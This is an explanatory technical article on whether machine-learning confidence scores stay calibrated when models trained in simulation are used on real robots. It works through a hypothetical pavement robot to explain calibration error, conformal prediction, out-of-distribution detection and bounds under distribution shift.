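# Does calibrated uncertainty survive the transfer from simulation to reality?

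## What are calibrated uncertainty and the sim-to-real gap?

A machine-learning model is calibrated when the confidence attached to its predictions matches how often they are right. Of a hundred predictions made at 80% confidence, about eighty should be correct. The sim-to-real gap is any difference between simulated and real images, physics, behaviour or conditions that changes how a system performs. Both matter in robotics, automated driving and spacecraft navigation, because engineers train and test much of their software in simulators and then use its confidence scores to guide decisions on real hardware. Simulation is hard to avoid in automated driving, for example, because a developer would need hundreds of millions of kilometres of road tests to show without it that an automated car kills no more often than a human driver, as Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues note in *The Reality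 Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026).

Suppose a small wheeled robot carries parcels along a pavement. Its developers trained the vision model on computer-generated street images, with correct labels supplied by the rendering software. For every camera frame, the model outputs a judgement, such as "path clear", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The planner keeps the robot at full speed when that confidence is at least 0.9 and slows it otherwise. In the simulator, the developers checked that "path clear" at 0.9 was right nine times in ten. If the model still outputs 0.9 when the robot approaches a real kerb in low sun after rain, but is right only seven times in ten under those conditions, the robot continues at full speed. Engineers call a wrong output a silent failure when nothing indicates that it is wrong.

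This robot is invented, but its parts exist. *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation* (2025) reports more than 50 hours of trials in real buildings, on a wheeled robot and a drone. In these trials, a navigation policy trained wholly in simulation had a success rate 31 percentage points higher than the same policy trained on real data. The rule for slowing down also has precedents. *Predicting Unobserved Space For Planning via Depth Map Augmentation* (2019) describes an earlier race car that a neural network drove faster than a cautious controller would have allowed. In unfamiliar surroundings, a novelty detector returned control to the cautious controller. Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, scored how familiar each region of an image was and gave the scores to the planner, which greatly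 reduced collisions with unfamiliar obstacles. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) describes an uncertainty model that went from a simulator to a real four-legged robot without retraining, with a laser scanner in place of the simulated height sensor.

A high success rate does not show whether a robot's confidence scores are calibrated. A robot can reach its goal in nine runs out of ten even when its scores are far too high, and the scores are meant to help in the run that fails.

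### Where the confidence comes from

A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible label. The softmax function raises the number *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so the results are positive and add up to 1. Most classifiers report the largest result as their confidence. This arithmetic doesn't ensure that predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are correct nine times in ten. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a top confidence of 0.67, and doubling all three raises it to 0.87 without changing the order of the labels.

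Other estimates measure disagreement between predictions. An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks, and the spread of their answers to one input serves as the uncertainty. With dropout, engineers get a similar spread from a single network by running it many times, each time with a random subset of its units switched off. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, describe both as approximations to a Bayesian calculation, which would weigh every model consistent with the training data.

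*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses an ensemble of networks that estimate future reward to screen new walking policies before they run on a real four-legged robot. The researchers recorded ten runs of an older, safe policy on that robot and measured how much the networks' estimates differed on these recordings. For one policy that walked stably in simulation, the difference exceeded the threshold, so they did not run it on the robot.

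A network that estimates a quantity such as distance or speed can also output a predicted variance. Training usually assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, but they seldom do. Angelopoulos and Bates point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) that even unlimited data would therefore not necessarily make the variance reliable.

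### Measuring calibration

None of these numbers comes with a guarantee, so researchers have to check them against labelled examples, usually with a reliability diagram. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains how to draw one by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence, calculating the share of correct predictions in each bin, and plotting that share against the confidence. A perfectly calibrated model gives a diagonal line, and points below the diagonal mean the model is overconfident.

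Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions. Suppose the pavement robot's model makes 100 predictions. Sixty have confidence 0.9, and 48 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.80. Forty have confidence 0.6, and 26 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.65. Then

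ECE = 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.60| = 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08.

The model is overconfident in its highest-confidence predictions and slightly underconfident in the rest. Without the absolute values, these two errors would partly cancel, leaving only the gap between an average confidence of 0.78 and an overall accuracy of 0.74.

A model can have a low ECE and still be badly calibrated on some predictions. ECE weights each bin by the number of predictions in it, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy in a rare bin barely changes the total, and a robot's predictions about pedestrians may fall in that bin. Binning can also hide errors, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. Suppose a bin holds 30 predictions at confidence 0.82, all correct, and 30 at 0.98, of which 24 are correct. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 0.90, so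 the gap is zero, even though each group's confidence is off by 0.18. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) construct a case in which the true calibration error is one half but the binned version is arbitrarily close to zero.

A more accurate model can be less well calibrated. On a standard set of small photographs, Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer one. The larger network was right more often, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The fix they favoured, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a single number chosen on held-out labelled examples. This keeps the labels in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. Temperature scaling is the simplest form of recalibration, which means adjusting confidence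 scores or thresholds without retraining the model.

The formal definition of calibration averages over a particular distribution of inputs, so calibration depends on both the model and the inputs. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs, such as a particular set of images.

### Ranking, and sets that contain the truth

To decide when to slow down, the pavement robot's planner needs ranking as well as calibration, meaning that wrong predictions should get lower confidence than right ones. If the model gave each of 100 predictions a confidence of 0.74 and 74 were right, its ECE would be zero, but the planner could not use the confidence to tell good frames from bad ones.

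The standard measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of another. If two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.5 and two wrong ones have 0.6 and 0.2, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

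Confidence scores can rank inputs well even when they are badly calibrated. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. Its average confidence was 91%, although the images contained no digits. But when a real digit was paired with a noise image, the digit scored higher about 90% of the time. A planner that treats the 91% as the probability of being correct will be badly wrong, but one that only compares scores to a well-chosen threshold can still catch most of the noise.

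Coverage is a separate property again, and it belongs to prediction sets. Instead of one label, the model returns a set of labels, and coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. Conformal prediction is a method that uses labelled calibration examples to build sets with a chosen coverage. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, keeps the calibration examples apart from the training data. For 90% coverage with 99 calibration examples it runs as follows:

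1. Train the model and freeze it. Set aside 99 labelled examples that played no part in the training.
2. Give each example a score that is large when the model is badly wrong. A common choice is 1 minus the softmax output for the true label.
3. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the threshold. (In general, add one to the number of examples, multiply by the desired coverage and round up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.)
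4. For a new image, put every label into the set whose score would be no larger than the threshold.

If the 90th score is 0.7, the set includes every label with a softmax output of at least 0.3. For a frame with outputs of 0.50 for "person", 0.35 for "signpost" and 0.15 for "shadow", the set contains "person" and "signpost", so a sensible planner brakes.

A counting argument explains why this works. The score of the new image's true label joins the 99 old scores, making 100. If the new score is equally likely to occupy any place in the sorted order, it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, in which case the set contains the true label. This holds however poor the model is, but a poor model produces large sets, and a set that lists every label is useless even though it always contains the true one.

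The argument does assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration and test examples could be swapped without changing their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though they are not independent. Successive frames from one drive generally are not exchangeable, because each resembles the one before. Rendered calibration images followed by real test images generally aren't either, so the guarantee no longer holds when the pavement robot has to rely on it for real images.

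Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average, over both the inputs and the random draw of calibration examples. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate the first average with two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. Prediction sets that always contain the truth for the large group and never for the small one have 90% coverage overall. If the large group is daytime frames and the small one is night frames, a robot's prediction sets can miss the truth in every night frame and still meet the 90% target. Coverage also varies with the calibration examples drawn. With 99 examples, the long-run coverage of a given calibrated system follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about three percentage points. With 1,000, Angelopoulos and Bates say it is typically between 88% and 92%. An observed coverage of 87% may therefore be due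 to chance in drawing a small calibration set, so a study that reports such a figure needs to state how many calibration examples it used.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the inputs the model was trained on. An OOD detector is designed to flag such inputs so that the robot can stop, slow down or ask for help. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the term and with the baseline method, which flags an input when the model's highest softmax output for it is low. Other detectors measure the distance between a new input and the training data, usually in the network's internal features.

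Sinha and colleagues concede that the field has no agreed definition of "unlike", and they separate several kinds of change. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when a drone trained on daytime images flies at night. Under label shift, the mix of answers changes, as when a pedestrian detector is used in a country with more pedestrians. Under concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes, as when worn actuators make a drone respond differently to the same command. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift, in which the kind of object is new. For a driving system, a horse-drawn carriage in clear weather may be a semantic shift, while a familiar van in thick fog is a covariate shift, and continuing carefully may be the right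 response to it.

*STOOD-X methodology* (2025) reports that the two most common measures of OOD detection are AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95). In this setting, AUROC is the chance that an unfamiliar input gets a higher alarm score than a familiar one. *What Information Matters?* (2026) defines FPR95 as the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

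Some papers use FPR95 in the reverse sense. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) and *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) count familiar inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. An FPR95 of 20% can therefore mean that a car brakes needlessly on a fifth of ordinary frames or that it misses a fifth of strange objects, depending on the convention. The name "false-positive rate at 95% detection" fits only the convention that counts needless braking.

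Neither measure accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 10 frames in 10,000 are unfamiliar and the false-positive rate at 95% detection is 10%. The detector then catches nine or ten of them and raises about 1,000 false alarms. An AUROC computed on a test set that is half unfamiliar doesn't show how far false alarms would outnumber correct ones.

### What differs between a simulator and the world

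Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) caution in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that the sim-to-real gap is a large collection of smaller gaps, not a single one. These smaller gaps affect confidence in different ways.

The most obvious difference is appearance. Simple renderers leave out lens flare and rolling-shutter distortion, and simulated laser scanners poorly reproduce how different materials reflect the beam. *How Real is CARLA's Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (Tan, B N and Chakravarthi, 2025) measured one such difference for event cameras, which register changes of brightness at each pixel instead of whole images. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, imitates such a camera by comparing successive rendered frames. On a fixed test set, a traffic detector trained only on CARLA's version scored 4.3 out of 100 in mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a detector finds and locates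 objects. A detector trained on about 86% real data scored 15.7. Test scores rose steadily with the share of real data, but the exact size of the benefit is uncertain because on the validation set the 86% detector scored only 12.2, while one trained on 71% real data scored 33.2.

Scene content is another source of the gap. Simulated scenes tend to have clean layouts and simplified objects, and a designer chooses what they contain. A pavement robot trained on simulated adults, cars and bins may encounter a rental scooter lying on its side. Photorealistic rendering would not help if the simulator never included a fallen scooter. *Physical AI* (2026) calls this a distribution gap and ranks it among the gaps that are easier to miss.

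The gap also comes from physics and actuation. In most simulators, a motor delivers the commanded force at once, but real motors lag. Simulators rarely model batteries, although a drop in voltage under load cuts the torque that a joint can produce. They also simplify friction and contact to run faster. Unlike a change of appearance, these errors change the right answer, because the same camera image and braking command lead to a different stopping distance in reality. *UEREBot* (2026), on a four-legged robot that dodges fast obstacles, reports success rates of 64% to 75% on its three measures over 200 real trials. These rates are lower than in simulation, which the paper attributes partly to terrain and contact.

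Other agents also behave differently in simulation. Simulated people mostly follow preset paths with a few basic reactions, and a learned policy can exploit that. If every simulated pedestrian steps aside, a robot that never yields does well in training. Its prediction that a person will move may be right 95% of the time in the simulator, but that rate might not hold for real pedestrians.

Sensors also fail in ways that simulators often omit. Depth cameras return images with missing data where surfaces are shiny or transparent. Real noise varies with temperature, motion and lighting and persists from one moment to the next, while many simulators add independent noise of a fixed size. Messages between components arrive late or get lost. *UEREBot* lists noise, missing measurements and brief occlusions among its causes of failure.

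All of these grow in closed loop, when the system's own actions determine what it senses next. If a robot brakes late, it ends up closer to the kerb, training seldom included views from that close, and its next estimate is worse. Lambertenghi and colleagues explain that the gap can then mislead a tester in two ways. A simulator that is easier than reality hides failures and gives false confidence, while one that produces failures of its own gives false alarms. They also caution that a test is rarely all simulated or all real. They divide a driving test into six components (scenario, actors, perception, localization, actuation and control), each of which may be simulated or real, as when a physical car brakes for virtual traffic.

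Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the two environments, from the performance gap, the difference in how well one policy does in each. A robust policy can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap, and they consider a perfect simulator neither attainable nor necessary. Confidence has to be compared separately, because calibration can get worse even when accuracy stays the same. For example, a detector might be right on 80% of frames in both simulation and reality, but have an average confidence of 0.80 on rendered frames and 0.95 on real ones. Its ECE on the real frames is then at least 0.15, and a planner that relies on that confidence will slow down too rarely.

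## Why would calibration fail outside the simulator?

Calibration is an average over inputs, so it can fail when the mix of inputs changes, even if the model and the correct label for each input stay the same. In a simplified version of the pavement robot, the vision model labels every frame "path clear" or "path blocked", always with a confidence of 0.9. It is right on 94% of frames in diffuse light and 54% in harsh light. In the simulator, 10% of frames have harsh light, so the accuracy is 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.90 and the model is perfectly calibrated. On the real pavement, half of the frames have harsh light, so the accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.74 and the ECE rises from 0 to 0.16.

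Both in the simulator and outside it, the model was slightly underconfident in diffuse light and badly overconfident in harsh light. These errors happened to cancel in the simulator's mix of frames. A model with a confidence of 0.94 in diffuse light and 0.54 in harsh light would be calibrated under any mix. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (Pampari and Ermon, 2020) makes this point generally. A classifier that had learned the true relation between inputs and labels would be calibrated on both the old and the new data, but classifiers trained on limited data do not fully learn that relation. According to *Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023), training also tends to discard information that does not help a classifier sort its training images. If the light does not help to tell clear paths from blocked ones, the network may discard information about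 it, and its confidence then cannot respond to the light.

A shift in the inputs can also make a classifier underconfident. Pampari and Ermon built an artificial two-class problem in which the inputs shifted but the labelling rule stayed the same. They recalibrated a classifier on the original data, after which 70% to 80% of the examples there with scores between 0.7 and 0.8 belonged to the positive class. On the shifted data, nearly all examples with scores in that range were positive, so the scores were too low. Overall, recalibrating on the original data could leave the classifier worse calibrated on the shifted data than not recalibrating it.

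### Reweighting the simulator

The change from 10% to 50% harsh light is a covariate shift, because each frame keeps its right answer and only the frequencies change. Importance weighting corrects for it. Each simulated frame *x* gets the weight

w(x) = P_real(x) / P_sim(x),

which is how much more common such a frame is in reality than in the simulator. Let L be any quantity with a value for each labelled frame, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Multiplying each simulated frame's probability by its weight gives its real probability, and the labels follow the same rule in both places, so

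E_real[L] = E_sim[w × L],

where E stands for the average over the real or simulated frames. In the example the weights are 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 for diffuse frames and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for harsh ones. The weighted accuracy in the simulator is 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.54 = 0.74, exactly the real figure. This takes no real labels, only enough unlabelled real frames to estimate how common harsh light is. An engineer can then replace the 0.9 with 0.74 and restore calibration, although a constant score still cannot rank frames.

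Weighting the frames reduces the effective sample size. The mean squared weight is 0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5² ≈ 2.8, and a common rule of thumb is to divide the number of examples by this figure, so 1,000 simulated frames are equivalent to about 360 real ones. The equivalent here is lower, about 260, because the model's success varies most on the harsh frames, which also have the largest weights. If only 1% of simulated frames had harsh light, each would have a weight of 50, the mean squared weight would be about 25, and ten frames in every thousand would determine half of the estimate.

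Engineers usually have to estimate the weights. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) does so with a second classifier, trained to tell simulated inputs from real ones. In a pool with equal numbers of both, one harsh frame in six is simulated, so the ideal classifier gives such a frame a 1/6 chance of being simulated. The weight is the chance that the frame is real divided by the chance that it is simulated, (5/6) / (1/6) = 5. If the classifier's output is 1/10 instead, the weight becomes 9. The paper shows that the mean squared error of the weights can be up to (1 + U)⁴ times that of the classifier, where U is the largest possible weight. For U = 5 the factor is 1,296, and for U = 50 it is about 6.8 million. These are worst cases, but they explain why the method is fragile when some conditions are rare in the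 simulator.

### Where reweighting breaks down

Suppose real harsh light also brings glare, which the simulator does not render, and the model is right on only 30% of real harsh frames. Its real accuracy is then 0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.62. Reweighting still gives 0.74, because it combines the real share of harsh frames with the simulated accuracy on them. More unlabelled real images would not help, since they don't show how often the model is right.

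Reweighting also fails if harsh frames never occur in the simulator, because their weight would be 0.5 divided by zero, which is undefined. Accuracy on the diffuse frames is 94%, but from the simulated data alone, real accuracy could be anywhere from 47% (every harsh frame wrong) to 97% (every harsh frame right). Park and colleagues therefore assume that any input with a high probability in reality also has a non-negligible probability in the training data.

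Reweighting simulated data to match real data requires that the two overlap and that the relation between input and answer stays the same. It is hard to satisfy both conditions at once. If the only input is whether the lighting is "harsh" or "diffuse", simulated and real frames overlap, but a real harsh frame with glare is harder than a rendered one, so the relation between input and answer has changed. If the input is the full grid of pixels, identical images more plausibly have identical right answers, but a renderer will almost never produce exactly the image that a real camera records, so reweighting fails. Even identical pixels may not be enough when the answer also depends on physics, as stopping distance does.

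Park and colleagues, like Pampari and Ermon, compute the weights from features inside a neural network. Park and colleagues train these features so that simulated and real inputs become hard to tell apart. This restores the overlap, but unlabelled data cannot show whether two inputs with the same features are equally likely to be classified correctly. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz conclude more broadly that estimating uncertainty may be impossible without strong assumptions, because a model always misses most features of its inputs.

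### A bound on real calibration error

If the exact error on real images is out of reach, an upper limit might still be useful. Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *AUGCAL*, derive one to motivate a training method, whose experiments showed better calibration on real images. The derivation assumes covariate shift and uses a calibration loss L that is never negative:

1. Importance weighting gives E_real[L] = E_sim[w × L].
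2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(E_sim[w²] × E_sim[L²]).
3. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so this is at most ½ E_sim[w²] + ½ E_sim[L²].
4. The first average, E_sim[w²], equals the sum of P_real(x)² / P_sim(x) over all inputs. This is 2 raised to the power of the Rényi divergence of order 2, a measure of how far the real inputs are from the simulated ones.

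Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that developers should reduce the calibration loss on simulated images and make those images more like real ones. Both recommendations are sensible, but the bound gives them little support.

One problem is that the final form of the bound can be too large to be informative. The weights average 1, so their mean square, which is 1 plus their variance, is at least 1. The bound is therefore at least one half, even when the simulator matches reality perfectly and the calibration loss is zero. In the example with harsh light, the divergence term alone is 2.8 / 2 = 1.4, while a calibration error cannot exceed 1. The bound at step 2, before the last averaging, has no such minimum and is more informative.

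The other problem is that importance weighting needs a value of L for each example, but calibration error is defined only for a group of predictions, because a single prediction at 0.9 is just right or wrong. Chattopadhyay and colleagues mainly use the gap between average accuracy and average confidence over a batch of images as their loss. For the pavement robot this gap is zero in the simulator, so inserting it into step 2 would give an upper limit of zero, when the real error is 0.16. The inequality is sound, but it does not apply to this quantity. One of the papers that Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite for the bound, *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020), makes the same mistake. It also writes ECE as if each example had its own value.

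A loss defined for each example gives a valid but loose limit. Let L be the distance between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). At a confidence of 0.9, L is 0.1 for right answers and 0.9 for wrong ones, and its mean square in the simulator is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Step 2 then gives a limit of √(2.78 × 0.09) = 0.5, about three times the actual error.

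Park and colleagues avoid the problem by using the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. Each example has its own Brier score, and the average is never smaller than the average squared calibration error. Wang and colleagues reject it because it mixes calibration with accuracy, and the example supports their objection. The model's Brier score on real data, computed from its confidence in its own answer, is 0.74 × 0.01 + 0.26 × 0.81 = 0.218, and miscalibration accounts for only 0.16² = 0.0256 of it. The rest arises because the model gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

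A better bound on ECE comes from changing the order of the steps. For each frame, subtract the confidence from the outcome and keep the sign. Multiply by the weight, add up the results within each confidence bin, and only then take absolute values. With exact weights this gives the real ECE of 0.16. Splitting each weight into 1 and (w − 1), and applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the second part, gives

real ECE ≤ simulated ECE + √(variance of w × mean squared gap between confidence and outcome).

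For the pavement robot, the limit is 0 + √(1.78 × 0.09) = 0.4. Unlike the bound in *AUGCAL*, it shrinks to the simulated ECE as the simulated and real inputs become identical. It still holds only under covariate shift. If glare made the model wrong on every harsh frame, the real ECE would be 0.90 − 0.47 = 0.43, above the limit.

### Bounds that allow any kind of shift

Another family of bounds requires neither weights nor the assumption of covariate shift. It uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If a quantity always lies between 0 and 1, its averages under the two distributions differ by at most this distance. This is because one distribution can be turned into the other by moving probability between outcomes,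 with the total amount moved equal to the distance, and moving that much probability changes the average by at most the same amount.

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, apply this to coverage. They observe that every kind of shift affects a conformal guarantee through the scores that measure how wrong the model is. The coverage on real data is the share of real scores at or below the threshold chosen in the simulator, as *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) also sets out. Counting 1 for each score at or below the threshold and 0 for each score above it gives

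real coverage ≥ simulated coverage − distance between simulated and real scores.

Suppose the pavement robot's developers want 85% coverage and use 1 minus the softmax output for the true label as the score. The score is 0.1 when the model is right and 0.9 when it is wrong. With a large simulated calibration set, the threshold is 0.1, so each prediction set contains only the model's answer. These sets contain the truth in 90% of simulated frames and 74% of real ones. The distance between the two score distributions is 0.16, so in this case the drop in coverage equals the bound. With glare, the distance is 0.28 and coverage is 62%, so the bound still holds, although reweighting no longer works.

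The total variation distance between the score distributions limits how much coverage can change, but the actual change is usually smaller. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) defines the coverage gap as the difference between the cumulative distributions of calibration and test scores at the threshold, so a shift affects coverage only if it changes the fraction of scores below it. If the 10% of scores above the threshold grow larger on real images, the total variation distance can be as high as 0.1, but coverage stays the same.

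Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound that allows each calibration example to come from a different distribution. When the examples are independent, coverage can fall below its target by at most about twice the total variation distance, a loss of up to 0.29 for the pavement robot without glare. Their method also lets engineers fix weights in advance so that the calibration examples most like the test case count more. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) applies a bound of this form to robot control, giving more weight to calibration points near the robot's planned state and action. Coverage stays close to its target if the distribution of errors changes gradually from one state to the next. But when every calibration example is simulated, weighting cannot remove a difference from reality that they all share.

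The same argument limits the probability of failure. Count 1 for each run that ends in a collision and 0 for each run that doesn't:

real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + distance between simulated and real outcomes.

If the robot hits something in 2% of simulated runs and the distance is 0.05, it does so in at most 7% of real runs. The limit is much less useful for rare failures, because the distance is added to the failure rate. With one collision in 10,000 simulated runs and a distance of 0.01, the real rate could be about one in 100. The limit would be much tighter under covariate shift with known weights. If no weight is above 5, the real failure rate is at most five times the simulated one, or five in 10,000.

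Small differences also accumulate over a run. Suppose that, after any history, the simulated and real distributions of what the robot perceives in the next frame differ by a total variation distance of 0.01. Over 100 frames, the distance between the distributions of whole runs can reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Using the bound also requires an estimate of the outcome distance. If engineers record only whether each run failed, the total variation distance between outcomes is the difference between the two failure rates, and the bound is circular. The bound is informative when they can limit the distance by other means. For example, they might measure the perception errors on labelled real images and have good reason to trust the simulated physics.

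### Why errors matter more than appearance

A developer could compare simulated and real images, or compare the model's errors on them. Applying the same function to two distributions never increases the distance between them, and computing an error is such a function. The bound that Barber and colleagues get from the errors is therefore never looser than the one from the raw data. It is often much tighter, because simulated and real images can differ in a great many dimensions, while an error is a single number.

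Suppose every real frame contains a faint noise pattern that the renderer never produces. The total variation distance between real and simulated images is then 1, so a bound based on images allows coverage to fall to zero. But if the model ignores the pattern, its errors have the same distribution in simulation and reality, and coverage does not change.

In the lighting example, 10% of frames are harsh in the simulator and 50% in the world, so the distance between the lighting conditions is 0.4. The distance between the errors is 0.16 without glare and 0.28 with it, and it would be zero if the model were right equally often in both kinds of light. Comparing only how often each kind of light occurs would give 0.4 in all three cases.

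Images that look alike to a person can also produce different errors. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) explains how this lowers coverage when a network estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from a photograph. The network locates 11 landmarks on the craft, and the conformal method draws a disk around each estimated location, with a radius equal to the threshold divided by the network's confidence. Suppose the threshold from synthetic images is 0.6 and the confidence is 0.1, so the radius is 6 pixels. If the network is off by 12 pixels on a real image with the same confidence, the true landmark lies outside the disk. If the confidence had dropped to 0.04, the radius would have been 15 pixels and the disk would have contained the landmark. Chenni and colleagues call the failure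 silent because the disks keep a plausible size and shape.

Comparing errors requires labelled real data, whereas comparing appearance does not. Correia and Louizos try to avoid the need for labels. In classification, the true label's score must lie between the smallest and largest scores of any label, and both are known for an unlabelled image. They concede that the resulting limits can be loose. For the pavement robot, the limits are useless because the two scores are 0.1 and 0.9 on every frame, so real coverage could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

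Even a known distance may be too large to correct for. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe a version of conformal prediction with a stricter threshold, for engineers who can assume a limit on the distance, but warn that a large shift can make the prediction region infinite. With a distance of 0.16, the pavement robot would need 101% coverage in the simulator to guarantee 85% in reality, so its prediction sets would have to contain both "path clear" and "path blocked" on every frame.

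## Do confidence scores learned from synthetic images hold on real ones?

A model trained on synthetic images can be well calibrated on real ones overall and still be very confident in its mistakes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured this in 2023 in experiments with *AUGCAL*, the training method they had motivated with a bound on calibration error on real images. They studied two standard transfers. In the first, they trained a segmentation model, which gives every pixel a class such as road or pedestrian, on about 25,000 labelled frames of the video game Grand Theft Auto V and tested it on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. In the second, VisDA, they trained a classifier on about 152,000 rendered images of 12 kinds of object and tested it on photographs.

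The models trained on real photographs without labels, a technique called unsupervised domain adaptation. One version, entropy minimisation, pushes the model towards confident predictions on the photographs. Another, self-training, has the model label the photographs and then learn from its own labels. Segmentation is usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class by the area they cover together, then averages over classes. A model trained only on the game scored 53 out of 100, self-training raised this to about 76, and an equivalent model trained on real labels scored about 81.

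The table shows results on Cityscapes for both kinds of adaptation, with and without *AUGCAL*. The fourth column is the ECE over wrong predictions only. Accuracy on these is zero, so the figure is the model's average confidence when it is wrong.

| Training | mIoU | ECE | ECE on wrong answers | Rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation | 65.7 | 0.053 | 0.777 | 45.9 |
| Entropy minimisation with *AUGCAL* | 70.3 | 0.034 | 0.730 | 62.7 |
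| Self-training | 75.6 | 0.029 | 0.819 | 68.9 |
| Self-training with *AUGCAL* | 75.9 | 0.025 | 0.791 | 70.4 |

Self-training produced a more accurate model with a lower ECE than entropy minimisation did, but that model was also more confident in its mistakes. The same happened with an older network design, whose average confidence in its mistakes was 0.76 after entropy minimisation and 0.86 after self-training. The adapted models labelled stretches of sidewalk as road with very high confidence, a mistake that would matter on a street.

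The ECE can be 0.029 while the error on wrong answers is 0.819 because only a small share of answers are wrong. If 5 pixels in 100 are wrong and have an average confidence of 0.82, they add at most 0.041 to the ECE. Correct pixels in the same bins with confidence below 1 cancel part of that.

A model can be highly confident in its mistakes and still be well calibrated, though. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.99 to 80 of every 100 pixels and 0.60 to the other 20, and its accuracy in each group matches its confidence exactly. It makes 8.8 mistakes per 100 pixels on average, and its average confidence in those mistakes is 0.64. A second model that assigns every pixel a confidence of 0.912 makes just as many mistakes and is also perfectly calibrated, but its average confidence in them is 0.912. The two models differ in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

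The last column of the table gives the prediction rejection ratio, which measures this separation. It tracks how fast the errors disappear when the least confident predictions are discarded first, with 0 for a random order and 100 for a perfect one. The ratio was much higher for self-training than for entropy minimisation. The more accurate model therefore had the more useful scores by Chattopadhyay and colleagues' own ranking measure, although they treat the rising confidence in mistakes as a loss of reliability. That confidence may rise because better adaptation mostly corrects the doubtful mistakes, leaving the confident ones. The remaining mistakes are still a danger to a planner with a fixed threshold, such as the pavement robot's 0.9.

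### Training for calibration on altered images

*AUGCAL* changes the training in two ways. First, it alters each synthetic image. The main version randomly changes the strength of each spatial frequency in the image, with the largest changes in the fine detail. This brought the game images about 10% closer to the photographs by one measure of distance between image features. Second, it adds a penalty for the gap between average confidence and accuracy on the altered images.

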